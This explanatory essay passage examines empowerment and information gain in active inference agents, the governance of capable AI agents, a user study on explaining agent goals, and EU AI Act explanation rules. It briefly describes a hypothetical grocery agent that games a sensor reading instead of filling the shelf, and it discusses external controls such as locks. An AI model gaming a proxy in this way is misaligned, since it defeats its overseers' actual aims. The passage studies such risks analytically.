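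Empowerment also depends on how the designer describes the observations. Wilson and colleagues point out that the standard T-maze in the *pymdp* library has separate observations for the agent's position, the reward and the arrow, which give 24 combinations. Each action then leads to a different set of observations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start. Agent A also observes its location and has four moves, so its empowerment is at the maximum of 2 bits both before and after the cue.

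Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about. For agent A, this restores the values of 1 and 1.585 bits. They also suggest that information gain could be restricted in the same way, but this would make agent A reckless. The reward outcome at the cue is always neutral, so if the restriction is taken literally, the cue would provide no information that counts. The cue's score would rise to 1.204, and the agent would gamble on an arm, which scores 0.714.

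Wilson and colleagues' main hypothesis is that actions which reduce uncertainty increase empowerment. The cue fits this hypothesis, but the arms don't, because finding cheese or a shock in an arm also tells the agent where the cheese is, yet its empowerment falls to zero. Wilson and colleagues report an information gain of zero for the arms because they give both arms a single hidden state that produces cheese or shock like a coin toss. But in a POMDP each observation depends only on the current hidden state, so an agent in that state would see a new coin toss on its second move. In the maze, the agent is trapped in the arm and gets the same result twice. The model therefore needs separate states for cheese and shock, and an arm then provides as much information as the cue. An auditor could have found this omission by comparing the model's predictions for the second move with what happens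 in the maze.

### Whether capable agents must be governed through their preferences

Wilson and colleagues also argue that the right way to control an AI agent depends on its empowerment. In their view, agents with no empowerment respond only to external controls such as physical constraints, agents with intermediate empowerment respond to direct controls and to changes in their preferences, and agents with maximum empowerment require "internalist" governance, which works through the agent's model and preferences.

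The paper tests neither kind of control, and its maze raises doubts about the argument. The agent starts in the middle category, enters the top one at the cue and drops to the bottom one when it reaches the cheese, so the appropriate form of governance would change twice in a single trial.

External controls also work on an agent with maximum empowerment. Suppose the agent has read an arrow pointing right, and the experimenter then locks the right arm. If the agent tries to go right, it stays at the cue, so two of its three actions have the same result and its empowerment falls from 1.585 bits to 1. It cannot get the cheese, whatever it prefers. The lock works by reducing the agent's empowerment, so high empowerment beforehand doesn't show that the lock will fail. Wilson and colleagues are right about agents with minimum empowerment, since changing a trapped agent's preferences doesn't affect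 what happens.

A better argument for controlling capable agents through their preferences, which doesn't depend on empowerment, is that a preference applies to every route an agent could take. A barrier blocks only the routes its builder thought of, and a capable agent in a large environment may find others. But a mistake in a preference also applies to every route, so a more capable version of the grocery agent would find more ways to make the sensor read "full". Greater capability therefore makes it more important both to get the preferences right and to have external controls in case they are wrong.

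Governing an agent through its preferences also requires being able to read and change them. If the preferences are in a C table, an auditor can read them there and change them with one edit. This is much harder with a neural network that has learned its goals from rewards, and most of the capable agents that worry policymakers are such networks.

### Whether explanations help people

An auditor's findings are of little use to people who can't understand them. Yet Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of the 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning they surveyed, according to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025). Towers and colleagues tested whether explanations help people work out what an agent is trying to do.

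Four agents learned to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One ate dots, one ate energy pills and then the ghosts, one tried to survive, and one tried to lose a life quickly. The 100 participants saw a moment from a game and an explanation of the agent's decision, then chose which of the four goals the agent had. Each participant answered four questions for each type of explanation. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

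| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what most influenced its next action | 22.5% |

Participants did clearly better than chance for all four goals only with the video. The reward forecast worked well for one goal, losing a life, where participants chose correctly 50.5% of the time. This was the only goal with negative rewards, so they only had to notice the sign. The forecast was close to useless for the other goals. This matters for active inference because a list of preference costs is also a numerical forecast of how well things will go.

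The video may have succeeded simply because watching the agent play helped people understand it. The study had no group that saw only ordinary footage, so it can't show whether an explanation helps more than watching alone.

Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. When they felt very confident about an answer based on the agent's next action, they were right only 20.8% of the time. They rated these sentences 3.50 out of 5 for helping them understand the goal and the videos 3.56, despite the large difference in accuracy. Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reports cannot establish whether an explanation works. They see the same combination of poor performance and high confidence in Septon and colleagues' earlier work on decomposed rewards.

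Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, that the survey had no attention checks, and that the agents sometimes played badly given their goals. Clearer instructions might raise the scores, but they would not explain why people were so confident in wrong answers.

Wilson and colleagues report no comparable test with active inference agents, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one. Participants who could see the preference table could read the agent's goal there, so the test would need to ask them something else. They could predict where the agent will go after a change to the maze, or look for a planted fault like the one in the grocery agent's sensor. One group should see only the agent's behaviour, so that the researchers could measure how much seeing the model helps.

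### What rules and standards require

The main explanation requirements in the European Union's AI Act cover "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in regulated products under Annex I. The requirements do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, as the technical standards were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

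A readable model would help most with technical documentation. The European Commission's online text of *Annex IV* requires the provider to describe the system's general logic, its main design choices and assumptions, what it is "designed to optimise for", and the relevance of its parameters. An active inference agent's tables contain much of this, with the goal in C and the assumptions about the world in A, B and D. The provider would still have to describe the inference method, planning method and choice rule. The annex also requires test logs and a description of changes over the system's lifetime, which the tables alone can't provide.

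The Act also requires logs, but they may not be detailed enough for a replay. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online text, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, including those that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It does not specifically mention beliefs or scores, so a provider could perhaps comply by logging only inputs and actions. An auditor could not tell from such a log whether the code had counted information twice for agent A. An active inference agent could easily log its beliefs and scores too.

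The European Commission's online text of *Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for the companies that use it, which the Act calls deployers, to interpret its output. It also requires instructions that deployers can understand. Score terms could meet the transparency requirement for users who know what information gain means. For everyone else, the provider would need to translate the terms into ordinary language, and the results of Towers and colleagues suggest testing whether users understand the translation instead of asking them whether they do.

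The 2026 regulation also makes full access a practical possibility. The EU's AI Office can order companies to provide access to the systems it supervises, explain those systems and keep relevant data. It can also appoint independent auditors. These powers would allow something like the five steps, though a readable model would make them much easier.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a risk management framework for AI in 2023. Albarracin and colleagues describe it as a guide for companies that includes explainability and interpretability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. A readable generative model fits that aim, but the framework is too general to specify how well anyone must understand the model.

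Albarracin and colleagues also hoped to scale up explainable agents using open standards from P2874, a working group of the engineering association IEEE. The group was then developing standard ways to model things, processes and the relationships between them, and all seven disclosed that they contributed to it. A shared format could help different auditors read a label the same way. But it would not make the label correct, and it would not have revealed to the grocery agent's designer that the sensor was a poor substitute for the shelf.

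*Article 86*, in the European Commission's online text, gives people affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most Annex III systems when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The postponement does not cover this article directly, but no system counts as high-risk until the postponed classification rules apply, according to a Council of the European Union document on the proposed delay. The right is therefore unlikely to have any practical effect before December 2027.

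EU data protection law already provides a related right to an explanation of automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) concerns an Austrian customer who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

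So if an active inference agent had made the credit assessment, giving the customer the agent's tables or a full replay would probably fail the court's test. A sentence such as "You would have got the contract with one missed payment instead of three" would come closer to passing, and an auditor could check it by rerunning the agent with one missed payment.
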